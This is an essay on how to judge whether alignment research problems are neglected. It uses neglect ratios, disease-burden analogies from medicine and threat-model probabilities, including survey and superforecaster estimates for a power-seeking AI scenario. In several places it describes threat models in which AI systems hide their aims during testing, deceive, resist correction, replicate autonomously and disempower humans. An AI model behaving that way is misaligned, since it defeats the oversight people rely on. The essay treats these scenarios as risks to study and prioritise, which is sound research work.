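# Judging neglect in alignment research without an independent measure of importance

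## What a claim of neglect has to show

A research problem is neglected when it gets less attention than its importance warrants. Funders and researchers make claims of neglect when deciding what to fund or work on next. In medicine, a critic can check such a claim against disease burden, the total health loss that a disease causes in a population. AI alignment research has no accepted equivalent, so anyone who claims that the field neglects a problem has to supply their own estimate of its importance, which the people they criticize are free to reject.

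Alignment research is research on making AI systems, including very capable ones, reliably act as their developers and users intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. Much of the work is interpretability (reading a model's internal workings), red-teaming (attacking a model to find out how it fails) or developing training methods that instil the intended behaviour. "Alignment" also has wider uses. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three: doing assigned tasks reliably, not worsening harmful social trends, and not taking over. The definition above covers the first and third but mostly leaves out the second, since a recommender system can do exactly what its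 designers want and still polarize its users.

A threat model is a described route by which AI could cause serious harm. In one, a system comes to pursue an aim its developers never intended, hides this during testing, and resists correction once it has the means. Uuk and colleagues drew from published threat models eight properties that contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception, situational awareness and autonomous replication. Each of the eight is a research topic in its own right. Threat models connect a piece of research to a harm, so arguments about importance often become arguments about threat models. Different threat models can also lead to opposite judgments of the same work. As Jha and colleagues point out, someone who fears harm from incompetent systems will want models to state fewer falsehoods, while someone who fears takeover may object that this work makes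 a dangerous system more competent.

### Easy problems and bottlenecks

In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, accused most of his colleagues of "streetlighting". The word comes from the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth claims that most of the field works on easy problems and neglects the ones that are "plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival". He assumes this without arguing for it in the post, refers doubters to earlier writings, and focuses on explaining how the field got that way.

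Wentworth's explanation is a selection model. Alice, a new researcher, spends some months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees no way to make progress on it, and leaves to work on governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. He gets small, tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. His output is easy to see, but its effect on anyone's survival is very hard to measure. Across the field, this process selects for researchers like Bob. Wentworth adds a psychological mechanism in which newcomers glimpse the core difficulty of a problem, see no way to start within the first few seconds, and reflexively switch to something easier.

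This is a believable account of why researchers might concentrate on the same problems, but it doesn't support the premise. Selection for visible output would push researchers toward easy problems whether or not those problems mattered, and Wentworth concedes in a parenthesis that the easy things may turn out to be the right ones.

Thomas Kwa replied in a later review on the same page that much of the supposed streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". Kwa grants that streetlighting is sometimes a problem and that AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. But he thinks most of the post reflects a difference of taste between a researcher who likes physics-style approaches and a field that on average does not. There are good arguments for Kwa's reply. Years spent on a problem that nobody knows how to approach may yield nothing, however important the problem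 is, and people usually approach hard problems by solving a simplified version first. But the simplified version is worth solving only if it helps solve the real one, and a stream of publishable results is poor evidence that it does.

Counting papers will not settle this. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, put 72% of 2,182 safety papers into three subdomains, a figure that both men could accept. Wentworth could see researchers crowding into problems that are easy to work on, and Kwa could see them going where they can make progress. They disagree about how much harm depends on each problem and how much progress effort would produce, and a count of papers measures neither. The same difficulty affects a larger study, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found two insular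 literatures, one on AI safety and one on AI ethics. Both communities warn that alignment gets too little investment, but they disagree about what alignment is. Jha and colleagues call the analysis valuable but observe that citation patterns cannot show whether the two groups' aims conflict.

### The neglect ratio

A claim of neglect involves three quantities that people often confuse. Importance is how much expected harm depends on a problem being solved, regardless of how hard it is or who works on it. Attention is the research effort a problem receives, measured in papers, people or money. Tractability is how much progress an added unit of effort would produce. The first month of work on a problem usually produces more progress than the hundredth, so the tractability of two problems can be compared fairly only at the same level of effort.

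The neglect ratio of a problem is its share of total importance divided by its share of total attention:

$$r_i = \frac{w_i / \sum_j w_j}{x_i / \sum_j x_j}$$

where $w_i$ is the importance of problem $i$ and $x_i$ the attention it gets. Above 1, the problem gets less attention than proportional; below 1, more.

In a hypothetical field with only two problems, the easy one, A, gets 90% of the attention and B gets 10%. If the two are equally important, A's ratio of importance share to attention share is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and B's is 0.5/0.1, or 5. These ratios depend heavily on the importance shares, as the other rows show with attention held at 90/10.

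| Importance of A / B | Neglect ratio of A | Neglect ratio of B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.56 | 5 |
| 10 / 90 | 0.11 | 9 |

So the same count of papers is consistent with either no neglect or a ninefold shortfall. A critic who reports only the 90/10 split, which nobody was disputing, has supplied half of the calculation.

### When attention should be proportional to importance

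Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with limited resources to "calibrate attention proportionally" among risks. This is the right target only if returns to effort have a particular shape.

Suppose that all problems are equally tractable and that each doubling of effort on a problem buys the same amount of progress. Progress then grows with the logarithm of effort, and a field with a fixed total of effort does best by maximizing

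$$\sum_i w_i \log x_i .$$

An extra unit of effort on problem $i$ is worth $w_i / x_i$. If $w_i / x_i$ is higher for one problem than for another, moving some effort from the second to the first raises the total, so $w_i / x_i$ must be the same for all problems at the optimum. This happens exactly when $x_i$ is proportional to $w_i$, and every neglect ratio is then 1.

Under these assumptions, the ratio for an area is proportional to how much good the next researcher would do there. In the 50/50 case it is 0.56 for A and 5 for B, so the next researcher would do nine times as much good on B as on A. Moving the whole field to an even split would do as much good as enlarging it by two thirds and keeping the 90/10 split.

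Kwa's objection applies once we drop the assumption of equal tractability. If we multiply each term by a factor $t_i$, the progress that doubling the effort produces on that problem, the best allocation becomes proportional to $w_i t_i$. If A is nine times as tractable as B and equally important, the best split is 90/10. B still has a neglect ratio of 5 at that split, even though no effort is misallocated.

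The ideal split also depends on the shape of the returns. If progress grows with the square root of effort, the field should maximize $\sum_i w_i \sqrt{x_i}$. An extra unit of effort is then worth $w_i / (2\sqrt{x_i})$, and making this equal across problems puts effort in proportion to the *square* of importance. With importance at 75/25, the larger problem is three times as important and should get nine times the effort, so the ideal split is again 90/10 and the smaller problem has a ratio of 2.5 even when effort is allocated ideally. Where returns fall off faster than logarithmically, less important problems deserve more than a proportional share. If two problems are equally important and equally tractable, an even split is best under logarithmic or square-root returns, although with square-root returns the next researcher on B does only three times as much good as one on A.

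The best-known argument for expecting logarithmic returns comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*. He imagines an area with many different problems whose difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. For example, about as many problems might take 10 to 100 units of work as take 100 to 1,000. Solving the second group then takes about ten times as much work as solving the first and brings about the same benefit, so total benefit grows with the logarithm of effort. This pattern holds roughly if researchers always take the problem with the best ratio of benefit to work, and also if they always take the easiest one next, which is streetlighting. If they work on all the problems at once, returns fall a little more slowly. In one of his spreadsheet models, with 100 problems, raising total effort from 200 to 1,000 units cut the marginal return to about a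 quarter, where a logarithm would give a fifth.

Two of Cotton-Barratt's assumptions are a problem for alignment. He assumes that benefit has no significant correlation with difficulty, and that no single discovery is far bigger than the next. If Wentworth is right, both assumptions fail, because the problems that decide survival are hard and are worth far more than the rest. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the approximation can break down towards the beginning or end of a field. His companion piece, Cotton-Barratt (2015), *The law of logarithmic returns*, finds support in data on drug approvals, experience curves and the history of research, among others. This is encouraging, but the data come from areas not closely related to alignment.

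A second argument for proportionality probably suits alignment better. Cotton-Barratt conjectures that if people know the benefit of solving each problem but not its difficulty, they should work on all the problems in parallel and allocate resources in proportion to benefit. He offers no proof, but alignment researchers disagree so much about what is tractable that they are close to the situation he describes. Proportional attention is therefore a sensible default until someone produces evidence on difficulty.

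By default, a ratio above 1 makes a problem a candidate for more effort and a closer look, but it does not prove misallocation. The closer look has to establish, among other things, whether any useful work can be done yet. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a post on rough estimates that combine importance, tractability and neglectedness, gives the example of deciding how to allocate the resources of space. The stakes are astronomical and the topic is neglected, yet doubling the investment might solve only a trivial portion of the problem, because so little of it can be worked on today. The post's partial remedy is to estimate only the accessible part and reduce its importance accordingly. An alignment problem that arises only in systems nobody has built may need the same treatment. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on how the careers organisation 80,000 Hours compares global problems, goes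 further and argues that neglect is much weaker evidence than even a shallow look at the problem itself.

### What "independent" means

All of this took the importance shares as given. An importance benchmark is a scale of importance to compare attention against (not a benchmark that tests AI models). It can be used to check a field only if it is independent of that field.

The measure of importance has to be independent of current attention. If an analyst measured importance by the number of papers on a problem, each problem's share of importance would equal its share of attention, and the ratio between them would always be 1, however the field divided its attention. More often the mistake is subtler, as when raters judge a problem important partly because they have read so much about it.

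The measure of importance also has to be independent of the people whose priorities are in question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, drawn from AI developers, government institutes, universities and civil society. It is hard to improve on as a statement of what the field considers urgent. But many contributors belong to organisations that do the research, so a close match between their list and the field's output would not show that the field had its priorities right, because those priorities would have produced both. A mismatch would be more informative, since it would show that the field was not doing what its own members call urgent. The same problem applies to critics. Wentworth has a research agenda of his own, so neither his ranking of problems nor the field's can serve as an independent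 check on the other.

The last requirement concerns incentives, which can bias the estimates even of people who do no alignment research. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race to powerful AI and also needs a safety strategy. Two safety thinkers offer him different threat models. In one, alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other, read generously, sometimes permits racing, and he adopts it as company doctrine. Any importance shares his staff then derived from it would be biased towards the company's plans, even if they had never looked at a count of papers. A funder who has staked their reputation on one research agenda has a similar problem, as does a critic raising money for a rival agenda. Being free of these influences would not make an estimate accurate, since shares drawn at random would also be free of them.

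## How disease burden serves as a benchmark in medicine

Medicine's benchmark for importance is disease burden, usually measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. The World Bank introduced the unit in its 1993 *World Development Report*. The Global Burden of Disease study, a regularly updated estimate of the health lost to each disease worldwide, has used it ever since.

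### What a DALY counts

The DALY is the sum of two quantities. Years of life lost are the deaths from a disease at each age, multiplied by the number of years that people of that age could still expect to live. Years lived with disability are the number of people living with the disease, multiplied by a disability weight that runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as being dead). Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, give the calculation in its current form, which for one year comes to

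$$\text{DALYs} = \sum_a d_a L_a + \sum_s n_s v_s$$

where $d_a$ is the number of deaths at age $a$, $L_a$ the remaining life expectancy at that age, $n_s$ the number of people in health state $s$, and $v_s$ the disability weight of that state.

Two hypothetical diseases can have the same burden even if only one of them is fatal. Disease A kills 1,000 people, each of whom loses 30 years of life, and makes another 50,000 ill for a year at a disability weight of 0.2. Its burden is 30,000 years of life lost plus 10,000 years lived with disability, or 40,000 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Disease B kills nobody, but 100,000 people are ill with it for a year at a disability weight of 0.4, which also comes to 40,000 DALYs. Measured by deaths alone, only A would matter. Measured in DALYs, the two are equally important, so if A gets 90% of research funding and B gets 10%, B has a neglect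 ratio of 5 (50% of the burden divided by 10% of the funding).

That ratio depends on B's disability weight, which is a judgment about how bad the illness is. If we halve the weight to 0.2, B's burden falls to 20,000 DALYs, a third of the total, and its neglect ratio falls to 3.3. Discounting future years, as the Global Burden of Disease study did until 2010, raises the ratio. A year lost decades from now then counts for less than a year lost today. At 3% a year, a common rate in global health, A's 30 lost years per death shrink to about 20. A's burden drops to 30,000 DALYs, and B's ratio (at the original weight) rises to 5.7.

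B is neglected under all of these assumptions. Without discounting, its weight would have to fall to about 0.044, a ninth of its starting value, for its neglect ratio to reach 1. When funding is this lopsided, people can disagree substantially about the scale and still agree on which disease is neglected.

### Where the numbers come from

Estimates of deaths and cases come mostly from records and surveys. In *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011) report that the US estimates draw on death certificates, national figures on new cases, and a systematic review of published studies of how common each disease is. Where data are missing, the Global Burden of Disease team estimates them with statistical models. Gillum and colleagues consider the US estimates particularly accurate and those for low-income countries much less certain.

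Disability weights need another source, because no register records how bad it is to be deaf. In 1993 a panel of public health experts assigned weights to six broad classes of disability. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reports that ten health experts rated 483 health states for the 1996 revision. They used the person trade-off, a technique in which they compared, for example, the value of extending healthy people's lives with that of extending the lives of people with a disabling condition.

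Medicine therefore had its own circularity. Anyone who used DALYs to check medical research priorities relied partly on the opinions of a few health professionals. Their sense of which conditions were serious could have come from the same training and habits that had shaped the research.

For the 2010 study, Salomon, Vos and colleagues asked the general public instead (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). They surveyed 13,902 people in households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the US, and another 16,328 through a website. Respondents read short, non-technical descriptions of two people in different states of health and chose the healthier one. The team then used regression to place the states on a scale, close together if respondents split almost evenly between them and far apart if nearly everyone made the same choice. Respondents in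 very different places gave similar answers. Results from the web survey, whose respondents had the most schooling, correlated at 0.89 with results from Tanzania, where respondents had the least.

The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.20 and the weight for infertility from 0.18 to 0.01, while the weight for untreated epilepsy rose from 0.15 to 0.42. A cut as deep as the one for infertility would more than erase the neglect of disease B. The change of raters may not explain all of these shifts, because the question changed too. The 1996 panel judged the value to society of averting a disease, whereas the public judged only who was healthier. Salomon and colleagues suspect that this narrower question accounts for part of the drop for blindness. Critics cited by Turner and colleagues object that a measure of lost health undervalues permanent disabilities, which can change a person's life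 without making them unwell.

Experts also kept some influence because they helped to write the descriptions, and what they left out could affect the answers. Salomon and colleagues think profound hearing loss may have scored low because its description did not mention anxiety or depression. A more serious limitation is that choosing the healthier of two living people does not show how either state compares with death. For that comparison, the team used extra questions about life-saving and disease-prevention programmes, which only some of the web respondents answered. Of the whole web sample, 93% had higher education, and the team had recruited partly through scientific journals and meetings and its own professional networks. The weighting of death against illness, on which any comparison of A with B depends, therefore still came from people fairly close to the experts. Later revisions draw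 on answers from more than 60,000 members of the public.

### How closely research money follows burden

Several teams have compared disease burden with spending by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. In 1999, Gross, Anderson and Powe compared NIH funding for 29 conditions in 1996 with six measures of their burden in 1994. Funding was unrelated to the numbers of new cases, existing cases and days in hospital, and weakly related to deaths and years of life lost. It was most closely related to DALYs, which accounted for 39% of the variation in funding between conditions.

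Gillum and colleagues repeated the exercise with funding from 2006 and burden from 2004. They got 33%, although the Institute of Medicine had since advised the NIH to pay more attention to burden. They fitted a line to the logarithms of funding and DALYs and looked for the conditions furthest from it. AIDS received $2,474 million more than the line predicted, diabetes $390 million more and perinatal conditions $297 million more. Depression received $719 million less than predicted, injuries $691 million less and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease $613 million less.

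These gaps are measured from a fitted line that shows what the NIH typically spends at a given burden, so the predictions come from the same allocations being judged. Funding along that line is not proportional to burden, since doubling a condition's DALYs goes with only 37% more money. The neglect ratios below use the study's figures for the 29 conditions, but take proportional funding as the standard.

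| Condition | Share of DALYs | Share of funding | Neglect ratio | Gap from fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 6.0% | 0.6% | 10.7 | −$613m |
| Depression | 16.6% | 2.8% | 5.9 | −$719m |
| Injuries | 16.3% | 3.0% | 5.5 | −$691m |
| Peptic ulcer disease | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 | −$105m |
| Diabetes | 5.4% | 8.7% | 0.62 | +$390m |
| Cervical cancer | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.56 | −$113m |
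| Perinatal conditions | 2.9% | 6.6% | 0.44 | +$297m |
| AIDS | 2.1% | 24.3% | 0.09 | +$2,474m |

The two methods agree about the extremes but not about smaller conditions. Peptic ulcer disease gets almost exactly its proportional share and cervical cancer gets nearly twice its share, yet both fall more than $100 million below the line. The ratios are rough, because the NIH counted some grants under several diseases and spends more than half its money on basic science that is hard to assign to any disease.

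The choice of scale can matter even more. In *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, Carter and Gevorkian studied 27 conditions from 1994 to 2019, using plain percentages instead of logarithms. When they left out HIV/AIDS, DALYs explained between 5% and 23% of the variance in funding, depending on the year. When they included it, the five measures of burden explained 0.4% on average. On a plain scale, one condition with a quarter of the money and 2% of the burden can dominate the result, whereas logarithms shrink its distance from the others. The two scales can therefore produce figures of 33% and close to zero for much the same budget.

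Other results vary with the diseases and measures chosen. Nimgaonkar, Mughal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*, compared burden with funding across 38 categories on a logarithmic scale and got 31% for 2017. Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl (2013) measured burden by deaths and hospitalizations instead of DALYs and reported a strong relationship with funding across 107 diseases.

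A disease's past funding predicts its current funding much better than its burden does. In *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021) examined 46 diseases and found that burden in 2019 explained 29% of the variance in that year's funding, while funding in 2008 explained 88%. Once they controlled for 2008 funding, burden was not a statistically significant predictor. Changes in burden were also barely correlated with changes in funding (0.08).

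Dementia was the main exception to this inertia. Its funding rose 352% after inflation, while its share of the disease burden rose 4%. Carter and Gevorkian attribute the increase to a deliberate political decision, and report that some researchers responded by mentioning Alzheimer's disease in barely related grants. When a topic becomes fashionable, counting labels on grants or papers is therefore likely to overstate somewhat the attention it receives.

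Research worldwide has been just as slow to change. In *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to help match 8.6 million articles, published between 1999 and 2021, to 16 categories of disease. They measured the mismatch between research and disease burden with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a weighted average of the logarithms of the ratios between research shares and burden shares. The divergence is zero only when every neglect ratio is 1. It fell by about half between 1999 and 2019.

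They then recalculated the trend with research shares held at their 1999 values, and the divergence fell by almost exactly the same amount. It did not fall at all when they held burden shares constant instead. Communicable diseases had declined, so the burden had shifted towards the diseases that researchers were already studying. A field's neglect ratios can therefore improve a great deal without anyone in it changing what they study. Researchers can change topics quickly when they have to, though. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of articles on respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from 3% to between 12% and 14%.

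### Objections to judging research by burden

People usually defend a mismatch between research and disease burden by appealing to scientific opportunity, since DALYs don't show where discoveries are possible. Kwa raises the same objection to Wentworth about alignment research.

Disease burden explains a low percentage of the variance in NIH funding, but differences in tractability make this weaker evidence of misallocation. If returns to funding are logarithmic, ideal funding for a disease is proportional to its burden multiplied by its tractability, so even a perfect funder's spending would not track burden exactly. If tractability were unrelated to burden and its logarithm had twice the variance of the logarithm of burden, burden would explain exactly a third of the variance in the logarithm of ideal funding. Nobody knows how much tractability varies between diseases, so nobody knows what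 percentage burden would explain if the NIH allocated its funding perfectly.

The slope of the line is harder to defend. If tractability were unrelated to burden, ideal funding would double, on average, whenever burden doubled. Gillum and colleagues found that actual funding rose by 37%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 63%, and the 2019 figures of Ballreich and colleagues imply about 46%. To justify this by opportunity, a defender of the NIH has to argue that research is systematically less productive on the most harmful diseases. That could be partly true, since effective ways of preventing tobacco-related disease already exist, for example, and new ones may be less necessary. The other possible justification is that returns fall off faster than logarithmically, which would favour diseases with smaller burdens.

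Ballreich and colleagues reply that if scientific opportunity determined funding, money would move between diseases as the science changed. They find it hard to believe that the chances of a breakthrough were distributed across diseases in 2019 as they had been 11 or 21 years before. Habit and lobbying are more natural explanations for the stable pattern of funding. Harold Varmus, then director of the NIH, told Congress in 1999 that commitments from previous years limited the money available for new grants. The economist Frank Lichtenberg found a correlation of 0.64 between the age of an NIH institute or centre and the logarithm of its budget. When Gillum and colleagues added the income of disease charities to their model, the explained variance rose to 41%. Opportunity may still play a part, but a funder who appeals to it should be able to name the diseases with the best opportunities and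 explain why they have stayed the same for twenty years.

A second objection is that burden data may be worst for the diseases that researchers have studied least. If few doctors can diagnose a condition, few cases reach the records, the burden looks small, and the neglect ratio looks acceptable. The burden of mental illness is hard to measure even where diagnosis is common. Nimgaonkar and colleagues point out that existing data cannot pick up subtle changes in the severity of disorders such as depression across a population. *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases* warns that errors in the disability weights can also have a dramatic effect on the estimates for common, mild conditions such as hearing loss and anaemia.

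Doctors fill in death certificates whether or not anyone funds research on the cause of death, and burden estimators model missing data instead of entering a zero. Depression directly causes few recorded deaths and its severity is hard to measure, so its neglect would have been easy to miss. Yet measured against disease burden, it was the most underfunded condition in both 1996 and 2006. The benchmark works well for conditions that doctors recognize but researchers neglect, but not for conditions that nobody recognizes. AI failures that few people look for present the same difficulty.

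Burden figures record only the harm that remains after treatment. Gillum and colleagues found perinatal conditions $124 million underfunded in 1996 and $297 million overfunded in 2006, mainly because their disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) had fallen by 55%. Moving money elsewhere is reasonable if further research could prevent only the remaining harm. But if continued research is keeping a disease's burden low, its current DALYs understate the harm that stopping would cause.

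### Fair shares

Schmallenbach and colleagues explicitly base their analysis on the norm that the distribution of research should follow the distribution of disease burden. Philosophers call a version of this norm the "fair share" principle, which holds that each disease should receive research resources in proportion to the suffering it causes. James Flory and Philip Kitcher proposed the principle, and Kitcher later discussed it with Julian Reiss.

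The principle is mainly about justice between rich and poor. In the 1990s the Global Forum for Health Research popularized the "10/90 gap", the claim that 10% of the world's health research funding went to diseases responsible for 90% of the burden. Taken literally, this gives those diseases a neglect ratio of 9, although scholars dispute the evidence behind the figure. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* reports a milder imbalance in publications. Diseases about equally common in rich and poor countries accounted for 13% of the global burden but 34% of the articles, a neglect ratio of 0.38.

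Fairness is a reason to fund research on diseases in proportion to their burden, even when nobody knows how quickly returns diminish. But patients benefit from research only if it succeeds, so a fair share of the budget does not help people with a disease that scientists cannot yet make progress on.

The principle helps much less in alignment research. Different diseases affect different people, and those with one disease can reasonably complain if most of the money goes to another. If AI systems escaped human control, the victims would be largely the same people whether the cause was strategic deception or autonomous replication, so studying one of these problems more than the other isn't unfair to any group. The case for proportional attention among such problems must therefore rest on efficiency.

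### Four tests of a benchmark

Four features make disease burden useful for judging research, and any substitute for it in alignment research can be tested for the same features.

The first is a common unit. Analysts can convert deaths, blindness and depression into lost years of healthy life, add them up, and calculate each disease's share of the total. The neglect ratio needs these shares, which can't be calculated from labels such as "serious" or "very serious". The common unit depends on contested disability weights, but the weights are public and anyone can recalculate the result with different ones.

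Burden also consists mostly of observed deaths and illnesses, so two people who disagree about the burden of stroke can settle much of the dispute with a better count. Gillum and colleagues tried projected burdens for 2015 and 2030 and got results similar to those for 2004, but those projections extended a long record of actual deaths and illnesses.

The third test is whether the people who produce the scale are separate from the people whose priorities it is used to judge. An institute at the University of Washington has led the Global Burden of Disease study since its 2010 edition, initially with money from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Congress and the NIH divide up the research budget. The separation is incomplete, because some of the epidemiologists whose studies feed the estimates may depend on research grants, but NIH officials cannot raise a disease's DALYs by declaring it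 a priority.

An analyst should choose the measure of disease burden before comparing it with funding. Gross and colleagues found that AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia were generously funded whether they predicted funding from deaths, years of life lost or DALYs, but whether some other diseases looked underfunded depended on the measure. A critic who could pick the measure after seeing the results could make several of those diseases look neglected. Gillum and colleagues limited their own choices by copying the design of the 1999 study and naming their main analysis in advance. Carter and Gevorkian, by contrast, left HIV/AIDS out of their main results after seeing how strongly it affected the results. They published both versions, so readers can see that leaving it out made the NIH look better.

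## Estimating importance from threat-model probabilities

Alignment researchers have no death certificates to count, but many of them have put probabilities on threat models, and an analyst can build a scale of importance from those. The analyst lists the threat models, gives each a probability and a loss, and estimates what fraction of each risk would disappear if researchers solved a particular problem. The importance of problem $i$ is then

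$$w_i = \sum_k p_k L_k f_{ik}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of threat model $k$, $L_k$ the loss if it happens, and $f_{ik}$ the fraction of that risk that solving problem $i$ would remove.

Suppose three scenarios would be equally bad and have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Solving problem X would cut the first risk by a fifth and the second by a tenth, so its importance is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.13. Solving problem Y would halve only the third risk, so its importance is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 instead, X's importance falls to 0.11 and Y's rises to 0.15. The neglect ratios below assume that X and Y make up the whole field and get equal attention.

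| Probabilities | Importance of X | Importance of Y | Neglect ratio of X | Neglect ratio of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Moving a little over four percentage points of probability from the first scenario to the third is enough to make X and Y equally important. Few people would claim that their probability for an AI catastrophe is accurate to within four points.

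The overall level of risk, however, makes no difference. If we divide all three probabilities by ten, both importances fall by the same factor and the ratios don't change. Two people who disagree greatly about how dangerous AI is can therefore still agree on which problems are neglected, provided they divide the risk among scenarios in the same proportions.

The fraction of a risk that solving a problem would remove is harder to estimate than the probability of the risk, but it affects the result just as much. At the original probabilities, X and Y tie if solving X would remove 14% of the first risk instead of 20%. Each fraction assumes that researchers solve the problem, however long that takes, because difficulty belongs under tractability and would otherwise be counted twice.

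The fractions for different problems also can't simply be added, because each depends on which other problems are solved. If either of two methods would prevent a scenario by itself, each has a fraction of 1 until the other is developed and 0 afterwards. If preventing the scenario takes both, developing only one removes none of the risk. An analyst therefore has to state what they assume about the rest of the field's work. If they assume that researchers will solve the popular problems anyway, their measure of importance depends partly on current attention.

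### A survey of scenarios

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett collected some of the probabilities needed for this calculation. In 2020 they sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom answered, and they published a summary in 2021. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category.

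In three of the scenarios, misaligned systems end up in control. Either one system becomes superintelligent very quickly, or many systems hide their pursuit of influence until something goes wrong, or systems gradually take over society while optimizing for measurable targets that don't capture what people want. The other two scenarios are deliberate misuse of AI and a war brought on by AI.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". But few respondents thought the scenarios equally likely. The interquartile ranges, which contain the middle half of the answers, were 15 to 31 percentage points wide. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. Respondents also reported low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

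Averaging the answers of people who hold strong but conflicting opinions produces a nearly flat scale. In the extreme case, six equal camps each put 100% on a different option, and the average is a sixth for every option, although nobody in the group believes that. The survey's respondents were some way from this extreme, since their answers differed from the average by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario, compared with about 28 for the six camps.

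A flat scale is of little use for judging neglect, because a problem's neglect then depends only on how few people work on it. Suppose that each of six research problems addresses a different one of the six options, and that solving it would remove the same fraction of the risk. All six are then equally important. A problem with 5% of the attention has a neglect ratio of 3.3, and one with 40% has a ratio of 0.42. Ranking the problems by neglect is the same as ranking them from least to most studied.

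Individual respondents would reach much stronger conclusions. If a problem gets 20% of the attention, its ratio is 3.5 for someone who gives the matching scenario a 70% probability and 0.25 for someone who gives it 5%. The flat average gives 0.83, which suggests attention is about right, but both respondents would disagree.

A funder who can't tell which camp is right has a reason to spread their money. The average is a fair summary of that uncertainty, but it is poor evidence that the scenarios are equally likely. Respondents also disagreed about the total risk. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, reports estimates from 0.1% to 100%, but this disagreement cancels out when we calculate shares.

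The survey is also old. Its respondents answered two years before ChatGPT's release, and their views were already changing. Since their first year in the field, 69% had lowered their probability for the sudden-superintelligence scenario. In a later elicitation, in 2023, forecasters answered questions about each step of one threat model.

### One threat model in six steps

The threat model came from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which breaks a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied:

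$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

He described the result as highly unstable. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and combinations of low and high values for the premises gave results from 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

His employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked outside reviewers for their own estimates, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects them. Among the twelve reviewers with public estimates, the overall probability ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (the alignment researcher Nate Soares), a factor of nearly four million. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *Superforecasting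 the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their final estimates, from May 2023. The table compares these with the estimates from the original report and four of the reviewers.

| Premise (given the earlier ones) | Original report | Super-forecasters | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Anonymous engineer | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI systems that plan and understand power becomes feasible | 65% | 80% | 77% | 10% | 90% | 75% |
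| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | 75% | 30% | 80% | 0.1% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 95% | 10% | 30% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% | 5% | 95% | 75% | 90% | 0.5% |
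| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | – | 70% | 98% |
| **Stated overall probability** | **5%** | **1%** | **65%** | **2%** | **2%** | **0.00002%** |

The chain alone does not rank research problems. Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied, a 10% relative cut in any of them cuts the total risk by 10%. Equal cuts in percentage points have different effects. Lowering a premise from 40% to 30% removes a quarter of the risk, while lowering one from 95% to 85% removes about a tenth. But the chain does not show how far research could move any premise, which is the fraction $f_{ik}$ again, and Carlsmith explicitly leaves aside which interventions are available and how they compare.

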